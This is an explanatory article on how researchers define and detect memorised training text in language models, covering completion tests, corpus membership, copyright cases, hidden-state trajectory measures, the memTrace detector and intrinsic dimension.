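# Detecting memorised training text in language models: internal geometry, completion tests and corpus search

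## What it means for a model to have memorised a text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical weights until the program predicts well what comes next across an enormous collection of documents, called the training data or corpus. Most of what a model writes appears in no document of the corpus, but sometimes it reproduces a stretch of one word for word, such as a licence notice, a phone number or a page of a novel. Researchers call this memorisation. They usually look for it by prompting the model and examining the output. Anyone who has the weights can also search the model's internal computation for patterns that accompany memorised text. Such a pattern identifies only a candidate, which is a passage that looks memorised but that no further test has confirmed. Confirming it takes some care because people use "memorised" for several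 different facts.

### Tokens, hidden states and probabilities

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's vector using the tokens before it. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state $h$ into a probability for each token in its vocabulary being next. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, write this step as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\gamma(h))$, where $\gamma$ rescales $h$, the matrix $W_U$ produces a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They also apply this step to hidden states from middle layers to see at which layer a token becomes the likely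 choice.

To generate text from a model's probabilities, a decoding procedure chooses a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, barring small differences in hardware and software. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives an example using Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Given the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the model with greedy decoding produces the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, and at each step one token has almost all the probability. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities instead, so their answers vary from run to run even though the weights stay the same.

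The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and products of this kind shrink quickly. In a worked example from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a model that gives every token a probability of 90% produces a particular 50-token string only about 0.5% of the time. A long string therefore has an appreciable probability only if the model is close to certain at nearly every token. Perplexity expresses the same thing per token, so that strings of different lengths become comparable:

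$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, given everything before it. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens at each step. With 90% at every token the perplexity is about 1.11, and 1 is the minimum.

### Three claims that share one word

Someone who says that a model has memorised a passage may mean any of these:

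- **Probability.** The model gives this string a high probability.
- **Membership.** The string was in the training data.
- **Cause.** The model gives the string a high probability because it trained on it.

Researchers can settle the claim about probability by running the model and the claim about membership by searching the corpus. The causal claim is harder to settle because it depends on what the same model would have done if it had not been trained on the string. Only the causal claim amounts to memorisation, and strictly speaking it includes the other two, so a finding of memorisation requires all three. In practice, researchers tend to establish probability and membership and then infer the cause.

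Membership needs its own definition because a corpus may contain a copy of the passage with one comma moved, and training on that copy has much the same effect on the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) fixes a string length, a measure of difference and a tolerance. A string is then a member if the corpus contains any string of that length that differs from it by no more than the tolerance, so a tolerance of zero requires an exact copy.

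A text's presence in the training data is weak evidence that the model has memorised it. The same group took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training corpus of OLMo 2 32B, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and decoded greedily. The model produced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the passages. This is a lower bound, because the model may have memorised other passages that this prompt does not elicit. Even so, a detector that perfectly identified training data would be a poor detector of memorised passages, since it would flag all 5,000.

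Probability alone is also not enough to establish memorisation, and it is less reliable for shorter strings. When Cooper and colleagues asked for only the next 10 tokens, the completion rate on training passages rose to 7.54%. They ran the same test on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after the model's training cutoff of December 2023, and estimated a false positive rate (the share of non-memorised passages that a test flags as memorised) of 1.84%. Ordinary predictability would therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent successes. At 50 tokens the false positive rate was 0.04%, based on a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

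A model can assign high probability to a string that was in its training data without that string being the cause. Stanford AI Lab describes an example from Pythia 6.9B, a model trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Given a fragment from a medical list of abbreviations, the model spells out the current abbreviation and then starts the next entry in the same format. Its output exactly matches a sequence that occurs only once in the Pile. However, a copy of the model saved before training reached that sequence produced the same continuation, so the model did not need that exposure to produce it. The count includes only exact copies, and the model had presumably learned the same expansions from other medical texts.

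The inference that a model gives a string high probability because it trained on that string is more reliable for some strings than for others. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats the usual completion test as an estimate of a causal effect, which assumes that the model would not have produced the string without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long and complex string, because the model is very unlikely to rank every token of it first by chance. For short or simple strings it may be false. Researchers can address this directly by comparing models trained with and without the passage, an approach called counterfactual memorisation, but this takes a lot of compute.

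### Discoverable extraction, and the words around it

The standard completion test takes 100 tokens from the training data and splits them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The experimenter gives the model the prefix, decodes greedily and checks whether the output matches the suffix exactly. If it does, the passage counts as discoverably extractable. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) states the general form. For a training example $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens, the condition is

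$$(g_\phi \circ f_\theta)^k(z_{1:a}) = z_{1:a+k}$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $g_\phi$ is the rule for choosing a token from its probabilities, and the exponent means that the two run $k$ times in a row. The same work goes on to replace the yes-or-no outcome with the probability of extracting the suffix.

The definition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which kept the suffix at 50 tokens and varied the length of the prefix. In its example, the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model supplies the digits when given the first four words. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a nearly identical definition, which requires the string to be in the training data and the model to generate it from the tokens that precede it. Neither definition requires the model to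 generate the string because it was trained on it, so the suffix has to be long enough to make other explanations unlikely.

The 50-token length is a convention. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, defends it as the field's minimum and equates it with about 37 words. Carlini and colleagues found that 50 tokens averaged 25 words, or 127 characters, in the Pile. Much of the gap is probably due to the Pile's source code, which breaks into shorter tokens than prose does. Chen and colleagues use 32 tokens for the prefix and 32 for the suffix instead. Readers need to check these settings before comparing memorisation rates from different papers.

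In a test for "discoverable" memorisation, the experimenter already has the passage and gives the model its true beginning, which an outsider usually could not do. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover. Attacks that start without the training data give a loose lower bound.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines three terms that help separate what a model contains from what it outputs. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. It regurgitates the piece when it generates such a copy, whatever the user wanted. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user set out to get the copy and succeeded. On this account, memorisation happens during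 training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone runs the model.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's example is the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which the newspaper filed in December 2023 after getting GPT-4 to output long stretches of its articles. OpenAI replied that the prompts were adversarial and not typical use. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's terms, that reply concerns whether the outputs were extraction or mere regurgitation. It doesn't affect whether the model had memorised the articles, because if the model output them, it had already memorised them.

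Many technical papers use the term more loosely, calling a passage memorised if it passes the completion test and unmemorised if it fails. This treats the result of one prompt as a fact about the weights. The difference matters for any method that relies on internal states, because a passage might leave a trace there and still fail the test. Cooper and colleagues state explicitly that failing to extract a string is not evidence that it was absent from the training data or that the model has not memorised it.

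### Who needs to know

The first concern was privacy, because web-scraped corpora contain names, addresses and phone numbers, and a model that reproduces them exposes people who never dealt with its developer. Such output is a leak only if the model produces it because it was trained on that data. A model that repeats a phone number from the user's prompt has leaked nothing from its training data, and neither has one that makes up a plausible number that happens to belong to somebody.

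Copyright disputes have since become the larger source of interest in memorisation. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of them.) Most concern the act of training, but two European rulings of 2025 depended on whether the model itself contains a copy. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of the photographs it had trained on. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and a model might count as one. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in the model only where the work is easy to extract.

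People who measure what models can do worry that developers may have trained a model on the questions or answers in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. The model's score then reflects recall as well as ability. Membership in the training corpus is a problem even if the model cannot recite a single question, because partial familiarity can raise a score. Evidence of verbatim memorisation greatly strengthens the case that recall affected the score.

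Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot directly check whether a text was in it, and the causal claim is even harder to test. Early work on such models used the public internet as a stand-in for the corpus, which included checking strings by hand with Google. Much of the research therefore relies on a few model families with open corpora. Chen and colleagues list several: Pythia, trained on the Pile; three generations of OLMo, each with its own published corpus, the first called Dolma; OpenLLaMA, trained on RedPajama; and StarCoder, trained on a collection of source code called The Stack. Pythia's saved checkpoints also make it useful, as the medical abbreviations showed.

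This reliance is a limitation because the models in that comparison run from 160 million to 32 billion weights, well below the largest commercial systems, and differ a great deal among themselves. StarCoder completed nearly 10% of sampled training sequences, and completion rates differed between families by up to a factor of one hundred. Code, mathematics and other strictly structured text made up about three quarters of what the Pythia models had memorised but less than half for OLMo 2, so a detector tuned on Pythia has mostly learned to recognise memorised code and markup.

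### Four passages

A capable model may continue a text with near certainty because it has stored the text, is applying a rule or is copying from a few lines up. In all three cases, almost all of the probability falls on one token at every step and the perplexity is close to 1, so these numbers can't be used to tell the cases apart.

A widely copied software licence appears at the top of a vast number of source files, so the model was trained on it many times. Carlini and colleagues found that the share of strings a model completes rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The licence counts as memorised under any of the definitions above, but no particular file is responsible, and removing one from the corpus would not affect the memorisation.

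A model that has learned to count can continue a sequence such as the numbers from 101 upwards, separated by commas, without having seen that stretch before. Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of predictability by giving GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, prompts from a sample of the Pile weighted towards repeated text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for GPT-Neo, a model of similar size that had trained on the Pile. The strings GPT-2 got right were largely number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases. Some of them may also have been in its own web data, so the 6% can't all be attributed to rule-following. A search of a large training corpus would probably find the counting sequence, but the sequence would still not be memorised text, because the model can continue it by counting.

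A model can repeat a text from its prompt without having memorised it. In Cooper's example, a user types "Repeat after me" followed by the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, and the chatbot repeats the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and others tested this kind of repetition on the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, using 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both sets at essentially the same rate. According to Stanford AI Lab, most models with around 7 billion weights have in fact memorised the *Harry Potter* sentence, but repeating it from the prompt is not evidence that they have.

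No rule generates a paragraph from the middle of a novel, and the paragraph is far too long for a model to produce by chance when the prompt does not contain it. Whether a model can reproduce such a paragraph varies widely by model and book. Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books and 14 open-weight models, and found that most models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which generated nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words of chapter one.

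## How the path of hidden states is measured

Perplexity can't separate memorised text from rule-following or copying, but it may be possible to tell them apart by the trajectory, the path that the hidden states trace from token to token. Researchers developed most measures of its shape to study prediction, reading times and reasoning, though the formulas apply to any text.

### Recording a trajectory

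To record a trajectory, a researcher runs the model once over the text and saves the hidden states at one chosen layer. The model does not have to generate anything, because a single run yields a hidden state for every token. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, uses 1,600 numbers per token at each layer, and a 50-token passage therefore becomes 50 points in a 1,600-dimensional space. The researcher then subtracts each point from the next:

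$$v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the hidden state of the $k$-th token and $v_k$ is a step, which has a length and a direction. Fifty hidden states give 49 steps and 48 turns between steps.

The same hidden states also form a path that follows one token up through the layers. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this path vertical and the path along the text horizontal. Each vertical step is the change that one layer makes to a token's vector, so a vertical path describes how the model processes one position rather than how it moves through a passage.

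Researchers use the same formula for both, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) average the hidden states over a prompt and measure how sharply that average turns from layer to layer. They report angles of about 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogy prompts, and 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that vary only the wording. These angles can't be compared with horizontal ones, which are usually much larger. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) mix the two up in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They describe the first language-model study of straightening as following a single token across layers, but that study took differences between neighbouring tokens.

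### The measures

Path length adds up the lengths of the steps. Directness divides the straight-line distance between the two ends by that total:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lVert v_k \rVert, \qquad D = \frac{\lVert x_n - x_1 \rVert}{L}$$

A path that returns to its starting point has a directness of 0, and one that never turns has a directness of 1.

Trajectory curvature is the average angle between successive steps:

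$$\theta_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert\, \lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}\right), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2}\theta_k$$

An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it reverses. The angle doesn't depend on the length of the steps, so a tiny step counts as much as a long one. A path can also have both low curvature and low directness. For example, a walk around a regular 36-sided polygon turns by only 10 degrees at each corner, but it ends where it began, so its directness is 0.

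Menger curvature uses the circle that passes through three consecutive points $A$, $B$ and $C$. It is one divided by the circle's radius, which works out as

$$\kappa = \frac{4\,\mathrm{Area}(ABC)}{|AB|\,|BC|\,|CA|}$$

Unlike the angle, $\kappa$ depends on scale, so doubling every coordinate halves it. It is also 0 when the path reverses and the third point lands between the first two, because the triangle then has no area. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) first rescales every step to length 1. The formula then reduces to $\kappa = 2\sin(\theta/2)$, which ranks individual turns in the same order as the angle.

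Extrapolation error asks how far a token lands from where the path was heading. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fits a straight line to the preceding hidden states by least squares, extends it by one step to a predicted point $\hat{x}_t$, and takes the distance to the actual state. With three preceding states this comes to

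$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{4x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} - 2x_{t-3}}{3}, \qquad e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert$$

The error is the distance to a point rather than to the line, so a state that overshoots along the line has a positive error even though the path has not turned.

TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points actually spreads, which researchers have also examined as a correlate of memorisation. For each point $i$ it takes the distance $r_{i,1}$ to the nearest other point and $r_{i,2}$ to the second nearest:

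$$\hat{d} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\right)^{-1}$$

TwoNN estimates the dimension $d$ of a set of points from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance, so the second neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than the first. For points scattered at random, the average logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first is $1/d$. TwoNN ignores the order of the tokens, so it describes the cloud of points and not the path through it.

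### A worked example

Three short paths in two dimensions show how the measures behave. All start at (0,0) and move to (1,0), and every step has length 1.

| Third point | Path length | Directness | Angle | Menger curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 0.71 | 90° | 1.41 |
| (0.5,0.87) | 2 | 0.5 | 120° | 1.73 |

In the second row, the ends of the path are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, and dividing by a path length of 2 gives 0.71. In the third row, the points form an equilateral triangle. Its inside angles are 60 degrees, so turning a corner changes the path's direction by 120 degrees.

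A line through the first two points predicts (2,0) as the third. The extrapolation errors are therefore 0, 1.41 and 1.73, which equal the Menger curvatures because all the steps have length 1. TwoNN fails on paths this short and assigns 2.2 dimensions to the straight path. More points would not help if they were evenly spaced, since the method assumes random scatter.

### How straight is straight?

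The equilateral triangle matters because it is roughly what pure chance produces. Suppose that hidden states were independent random points in $d$ dimensions, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. For three of them in a row, the two steps have the expected product

$$E[(x_2 - x_1)\cdot(x_3 - x_2)] = E[x_2 \cdot x_3 - x_2 \cdot x_2 - x_1 \cdot x_3 + x_1 \cdot x_2] = -d\sigma^2$$

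Products of different points average to zero, which leaves only the term $-x_2 \cdot x_2$. The squared length of each step averages $2d\sigma^2$. When $d$ is large, the actual values stay close to these averages, so

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{-d\sigma^2}{2d\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{2}, \qquad \theta \approx 120^\circ$$

The path turns back on itself because both steps share the middle point. If $x_2$ happens to lie far out in some direction, the first step goes that way and the second usually returns.

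The chance level is different for a random walk, where the steps are independent rather than the points. Two independent directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the expected angle between consecutive steps is 90 degrees. An average of 105 degrees is straighter than independent points would give but more crooked than a random walk. Published studies mostly avoid choosing between the two chance levels by comparing each layer with the model's first layer, or real text with shuffled text.

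### Straightening in ordinary text

Vision researchers proposed that the brain re-encodes a sequence of images along a straighter path so that the next image is easier to predict. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) first tested this idea on language models in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL. Average curvature fell by roughly ten degrees on their plots from the first layer to the middle layers, and in many sentences it rose again towards the final layers. Curvature did not fall this way in an untrained copy of the model. Larger models straightened sentences more, as did models trained on more text, up to about 100 million tokens.

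The fall is modest in absolute terms, and "straight" in this literature means less jagged than some comparison. The sentence averages in the scatter plots lie roughly between 100 and 130 degrees, so even in the middle layers, where the paths are straightest, they turn by more than 90 degrees at a typical token.

In another experiment, Hosseini and Fedorenko gave the model the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven by greedy decoding. The model's continuations were straighter than the human ones from about layer 7 onwards, with the widest gap near layer 20. Output can therefore have low curvature simply because the model generated it, so the fair comparison for text suspected of being memorised is other greedy output rather than human prose.

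Straighter passages are slightly more predictable, as expected if straightness helps prediction. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) compares the average of three recent angles with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model is nearly certain. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for around 2% of the variation in entropy. The researchers also shifted hidden states in the middle layers by a fifth of a step. Shifts along the recent path changed curvature and entropy together, while shifts in arbitrary directions had no reliable effect. This is reasonable evidence that the link is more than a coincidence, but it is far too weak a link to infer a model's certainty from the shape of the path.

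Hosseini, Li and colleagues extended this work to a larger and newer model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. They took 600 narrative passages and made a control version of each by shuffling its tokens. The natural passages straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and the shuffled ones straightened much less. Vocabulary alone can't explain this gap, because shuffling keeps the same tokens. They plotted the gap but didn't report its size as a number.

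Their tests of context length used artificial text. They placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and wrote out random walks across it, so that each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. The model could learn the layout only from the walk itself. They then measured the path over a five-word test walk under three conditions, with 200 sequences in each:

- **Short context.** The test walk came within the first 64 tokens.
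- **Long context.** It came within the last 64 tokens of a much longer sequence, up to 1,024 tokens.
- **Long context with a repeat.** It came at the end again, and the same five words had also appeared once near the start.

In layers 15 to 25, the test walk was straighter in long contexts than in short ones by 0.75 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen long-context walk would be straighter than a randomly chosen short-context one about 70% of the time. The walk's single earlier appearance made no detectable difference (0.007 standard deviations). The model had apparently learned the grid and did not need to copy. Text that occurs many times may still have an effect, and another experiment in the same study suggests that it does.

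That experiment used lists of worked questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals. The path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with each example, which is one way that repetition can produce a false positive. The path through the answers did not straighten, even though Hosseini and colleagues had kept only sequences that the model answered correctly. A model can evidently predict what comes next without its path becoming straighter.

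### Extrapolation error and surprisal

Barenholtz's measure, extrapolation error, is even less related to predictability. He compared it with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Across about 10,000 words of English stories, using layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2, the correlation was 0.044. Two Pythia models gave 0.046 and 0.047. Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities as surprisal, so extrapolation error could in principle add something that perplexity misses. It could also be noisy, although it made a small independent contribution to predicting how long people took to read each word.

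The words on which the two measures disagree suggest what affects extrapolation error. "And" and "that" were often unsurprising but moved the hidden state away from its extrapolated path, presumably because they open a new clause. The hidden state stayed closer to that path at rarer nouns such as "ocean" and "manor", which were surprising but fitted the story so far.

Barenholtz also checked whether the fitted line points the same way as the next step. At layer 6 the absolute cosine between them was 0.44. He compares this with a chance level of 0.029, which assumes that the two directions are independent. However, the line and the next step share a point. For independent points, the calculation that gave 120 degrees gives a cosine of about -0.5 here, and taking the absolute value turns this into 0.5. One word further on, where the line and the step no longer share a point, the measured value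 drops to 0.10. The 0.44 is therefore poor evidence that the path keeps its direction even for one step. Barenholtz concludes that direction does not last beyond a single word at this layer.

### What distorts the measurements

**Passage length.** Directness falls as a path gets longer, whatever the text. In a path of $n$ independent random points, the distance between the two ends is about the same as a single step, so directness is roughly $1/(n-1)$, or 0.02 for 50 tokens and 0.01 for 100. For a random walk it is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.14 for 50 tokens and 0.10 for 100.

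Differences in answer length can reverse a finding. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the hidden states of models trained to reason at length as the models solved 500 programming problems. Harder problems seemed to produce much less direct paths, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness, but they also led to longer answers. After the researchers removed the part of directness that the logarithm of answer length could predict, the correlation became +0.41. Length also distorted TwoNN, whose correlation with difficulty went from −0.41 to +0.03 after the same correction.

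The correction for length is open to dispute. When Gjølbye and colleagues tried four ways of removing the effect of length, two agreed closely on directness and the others did not. Comparing passages with the same number of tokens avoids the need for a correction, and this is easy in completion tests because their lengths are fixed. The passages should also come at the same point in the context, since paths in the grid experiment were straighter late in a sequence.

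**Choice of layer.** Curvature is lowest in the middle of the network (around layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, according to King and colleagues), so a result from one layer may not hold at another. Gjølbye and colleagues found that, on a set of logic puzzles, the length-corrected correlation for a typical reasoning model ranged from −0.30 at one layer to +0.49 at another. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best result will often find an apparent effect by chance. Gjølbye and colleagues guard against this by fixing five evenly spaced layers in advance and reporting the median.

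The number of preceding states used in an extrapolation matters in the same way. Barenholtz used his measure to predict reading times for sentences that mislead the reader at first. He compared models using AIC, a standard score for statistical models. Adding extrapolation error at layer 6 improved the score by 10.7 points with a three-word window, not at all with a five-word window and by 31.4 points with a seven-word window, a pattern that no obvious theory predicts.

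In many language models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, especially at the first token. A large coordinate that stays constant cancels when the researcher subtracts neighbouring states, but one that is large only at the first token can make a wandering path look direct. Suppose the first state lies 100 units away from the others and every later step has length 1. A 50-token path then has a length of about 148 and a net displacement of about 100, so its directness is about 0.68 however much it wanders after the first token. The researcher can avoid this distortion by leaving out the first token.

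A coordinate that swings widely at every token is harder to deal with. It dominates every step, so each angle is close to 0 degrees if the coordinate keeps moving in the same direction and close to 180 degrees if it reverses. The average for independent points is still 120 degrees, but the average for a single passage becomes very noisy. A milder case might explain an odd result from Barenholtz, who found that the absolute cosine at GPT-2's final layer stayed at 0.54 three words ahead. He interprets this as lasting direction, but a single coordinate that supplied about half of every step's squared length would give a similar number, even if it moved back and forth at random. Dividing each coordinate by its usual spread is a simple check. If the result then disappears, it probably depended on a few coordinates.

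The closest evidence on whether punctuation affects the path comes from the ends of sentences. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) aligned a model's hidden states to the sentence boundaries in a set of stories. The path straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence, where local intrinsic dimension also peaked. Step length and surprisal peaked just afterwards, as the next sentence began. Dialogue in short sentences contains many more of these boundaries than a legal clause of the same length, so the two could differ in average curvature even if the model had memorised neither.

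## Whether memorised passages leave a distinctive path

When a model recites a memorised passage, only one continuation is likely at each token, whereas many are possible when it writes something new. Each hidden state in a recited passage should therefore nearly determine the next. If so, the hidden states should follow a smoother path than they do for other text, and they should return to that path after a small disturbance.

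This argument has gaps. A path can be fully determined and still be crooked, since the hidden states of a recited paragraph must represent its words in order, and those words may turn the path at every step. There is even some reason to expect a crooked path in the last layers. Each hidden state there has to identify the next token, so when a model recites a novel, successive states must strongly favour unrelated words. Similarly, Hosseini and colleagues found that the path through correctly predicted answers in their lists of questions and answers did not straighten.

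Under greedy decoding, the whole context determines the next token whether or not the text is memorised, so memorisation can only change how large a disturbance it takes to alter that token. A single hidden state is not enough to determine the next token or the next hidden state. When Jaca and colleagues measured how far two nearby runs drifted apart, the result fluctuated strongly if they compared one hidden state at a time. They conclude that a hidden state mostly describes its own token and that the model's working state is spread over the entire context.

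Memorised text would also have to be smoother than ordinary text to leave a distinctive path, and ordinary text may already have some continuity. Barenholtz suggests that people plan a few words ahead when they write, and that models learn this continuity from their training data.

### memTrace and the detection of training data

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) describes memTrace, a method from Amazon's AWS AI Labs that searches for such traces in language models. The method runs a model over a passage and computes numbers from every layer, 2,085 in total for Pythia-1B. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns from labelled examples to tell training passages from others.

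Of these numbers, 431 describe how each token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. For token $t$ and layer $l$, memTrace records the size of the change and the similarity of the two states:

$$\lVert h_t^{(l+1)} - h_t^{(l)} \rVert, \qquad \cos\left(h_t^{(l+1)},\, h_t^{(l)}\right)$$

It then summarises both across the passage by their average, extremes and spread. The reasoning is that a model can take a shortcut through memorised text, so its hidden states should change less between layers and settle earlier. These features describe the vertical path through the layers, not the horizontal path along the text. They don't measure the vertical path's curvature, because the cosine compares hidden states rather than the steps between them. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* measures this curvature by comparing the directions of successive steps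 between layers.

Another 705 numbers describe attention, the mechanism a layer uses to weight earlier tokens when it revises the current one. They cover how concentrated the weights are, how far back they reach and how much weight goes to the previous token. Some describe individual attention heads, the parallel sets of weights within a layer. A further 650 describe the model's confidence in its predictions.

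Makhija and colleagues tested memTrace on four Pythia models, LLaMA 7B and two GPT-Neo models. Most of the passages came from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes 1,000 passages per subject from the Pile's training set and 1,000 from its test set. The others were Wikipedia articles from WikiMIA and book excerpts from BookMIA.

The results are given as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each range in the table covers the seven models.

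| Passages | AUC of perplexity | AUC of memTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (MIMIR) | 0.50–0.54 | 0.65–0.90 |
| PubMed Central (MIMIR) | 0.49–0.52 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Hacker News (MIMIR) | 0.49–0.52 | 0.71–0.85 |
| GitHub (MIMIR) | 0.61–0.70 | 0.67–0.78 |
| WikiMIA | 0.58–0.65 | 0.79–0.94 |
| BookMIA | 0.57–0.61 | 0.91–0.99 |

Makhija and colleagues give an average AUC of 0.85, although the 42 results behind this table average about 0.83. Both figures are far above the AUC for perplexity. However, the positive examples are passages from the training data, whether or not the model can recite them, so the scores measure how well the method detects that a passage was in the training data. Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have memorised the passages.

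Suppose a model can recite 1% of the training passages, a little more than the 0.74% that Cooper and colleagues found for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. A detector that recognised those passages perfectly and guessed on all the others would have an AUC of only 0.505. An AUC of 0.85 on such a sample must therefore come mainly from passages that the model can't recite.

Some of the signal could come from the model having seen the passages in training, and some could come from differences in subject or style between the training and non-training passages, a known flaw of membership benchmarks. Unlike perplexity, memTrace can learn such differences because it trains on labelled examples. memTrace's score also depends on which non-training passages the benchmark includes. For Pythia-1B on GitHub, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.84 when the benchmark excluded those that shared 20% or more of their 13-grams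 (runs of 13 units of text) with the training data.

Makhija and colleagues also tested altered passages, in which another language model had replaced about 15% of the words. For Wikipedia and Pythia-1B, the classifier recognised only 14.6% of the altered training passages. This could mean that memTrace responds to exact wording, or equally that the substitutions changed the hidden states by making the text less natural.

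memTrace does include one group of features for the horizontal path, and the reason given for it is the smoothness hypothesis. A model that has learned the exact order of the tokens can anticipate the next one, so its representation of the context should evolve more smoothly. The features track how far each new token moves the running average of the hidden states. If $\bar{h}_i$ is the average of the first $i$ states, then

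$$\lVert \bar{h}_{i+1} - \bar{h}_i \rVert = \frac{\lVert h_{i+1} - \bar{h}_i \rVert}{i+1}$$

This measure is the new state's distance from the average so far, divided by its position in the passage. It tends to shrink as the passage goes on, whatever the text, and it doesn't measure turns in the path. The group ranked fifth of six in importance to the classifier, but this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because the measure is crude and the group is small.

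Makhija and colleagues expected the confidence features to show steadier confidence on training text, but the model's entropy varied more from token to token there than on unseen text. They suggest that the model recognises certain "anchor positions", where it becomes extremely certain, and is less certain in between. During recitation, the model should be nearly certain of almost every token, so this result is another sign that memTrace mostly detects something other than recitation.

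### Intrinsic dimension

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether GPT-Neo models of four sizes could recite 150-token sequences from the Pile. He gave each model the beginning of each sequence and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. He then compared the completion rate with each sequence's intrinsic dimension, as estimated by TwoNN. A website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, while a travel writer's description of hippos and a lakeside town had a dimension of 9.07.

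The relationship depended on how many exact copies of a sequence the Pile contained:

- **Fewer than 10 copies.** Models of every size memorised low-dimensional sequences more often than high-dimensional ones.
- **10 to 99 copies.** The larger models showed the same pattern more weakly. In the small models it reversed slightly.
- **100 to 999 copies.** Dimension made almost no difference.

Arnold measured dimension in the embeddings of BERT, a separate language model, so the number describes the text, not its path inside GPT-Neo. A privacy policy would score 2.08 even if GPT-Neo had never trained on it. Low dimension may help predict which texts a model will memorise, but it can't show that a model has memorised them.

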